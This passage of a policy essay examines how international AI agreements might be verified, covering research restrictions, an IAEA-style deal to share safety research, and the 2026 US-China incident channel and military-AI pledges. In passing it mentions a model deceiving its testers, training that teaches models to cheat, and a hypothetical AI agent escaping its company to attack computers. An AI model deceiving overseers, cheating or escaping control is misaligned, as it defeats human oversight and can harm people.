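A treaty could try to slow the improvement of algorithms by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check compliance and notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas, that few people can advance the most capable AI, and that AI will probably do more of the research. The first two facts would help inspectors, who could watch large experiments and a small number of experts. But a ban on research would still be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because ideas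 take up no space and use no electricity.

### Sharing safety research

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes a deal in which countries receive shared discoveries in return for restraint. It models the deal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. According to the draft, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. Alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of that restraint.

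Sharing technology can persuade a follower to stop racing when payments cannot. If the leader pays in one lump sum, the follower can take the money and resume racing. If the leader promises regular payments, it can stop paying once the follower is too far behind to catch up, and a follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

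The draft finds that such deals can survive even if neither side can perfectly monitor the other. It suggests that a leader would struggle to profit from its discoveries while hiding them from the follower, because it would have to put them into products. That argument has weakened since 2022. AI companies now use unreleased models for their own research, so they can benefit from a discovery for months without selling it.

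Safety research seems like the natural thing to share. An accident with a Chinese or American model could harm people in both countries, so each gains if the other knows how to prevent one. The leading country might benefit from sharing even if the follower gave nothing back. Sharing would also reduce the follower's need to steal safety methods, though these are probably not what most thieves want.

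The objection is that safety research can also make models more capable. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it less likely to say harmful things, but also much better at following instructions, and so more useful to a business or an army. A method for keeping an AI agent under control over a long task would let its owner trust it with longer tasks. The follower might then move faster because it felt safer. Critics of the treaty that inspired the draft have similarly argued that help with civilian reactors spread knowledge useful for weapons.

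Harack and colleagues think an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks is already feasible, but only if the sender can tolerate the danger that the receiver will misuse that knowledge. The danger depends heavily on what is shared. A report that a model deceived its testers, or a warning that a certain kind of training task teaches models to cheat, reveals much less about how to build a better model than a complete training method does. Tests of dangerous abilities fall in between because they can also serve as instructions. Governments could therefore begin with accident reports and general testing methods, which is roughly what the United States and China discussed in the autumn of 2026.

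### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The September summit in Washington produced a channel for AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel.

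Trump, who had said that a leader should not open up its technology, made clear that the dialogue would not slow American development. He told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News). This fits Stafford and Trager's finding that a follower can be too far behind to force a deal. A president who believes his country is well ahead feels little pressure to make a deal, even if he is wrong about the lead.

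Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more specific plans on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

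Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Relations over technology were tense. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a method Chinese companies had been using to get around limits on buying them.

The main result on AI concerned its military use. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts, quoting China's state news agency, Xinhua, as saying only that Xi had called for the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer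 China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also reports Xi's appeal but no military commitment. There is no joint text, so it is hard to say exactly what China promised.

On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, though he acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management (Interfax-Ukraine). A treaty with international inspectors would be the sort of control he rejected. He might more readily accept an agreement with China alone, but he has shown no interest in one that limits American development.

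The reports of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention any exchange of testing methods. The two governments agreed to create the incident channel, but by early December neither appears to have announced that it was working or that anyone had used it. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December, so they may still add the missing details.

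None of this is verification. The incident channel would depend on each government to report its own accidents, and the other would have no agreed way to discover unreported ones. Each government also has reasons to stay silent, since an honest report might reveal what its models can do or where its defences are weak. A working channel could still help in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American computers, a quick explanation that Washington believed might stop it from treating the incident as a deliberate attack.

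The promise about military decisions is even harder to check. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI weapons as the least verifiable agreement they consider, and see only limited prospects for verifying them even after five years of work. A drone that needs a human's approval before it fires can look the same as one that doesn't, and no military is likely to let its rival read the code to tell them apart. A software update could also turn one into the other.

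The proposed exchange of testing practices comes closest to being useful for verification. If the two governments tested models the same way, they could later check each other's claims about what a model can do. They would first have to give each other's inspectors some access to the models, which neither appears to have offered.
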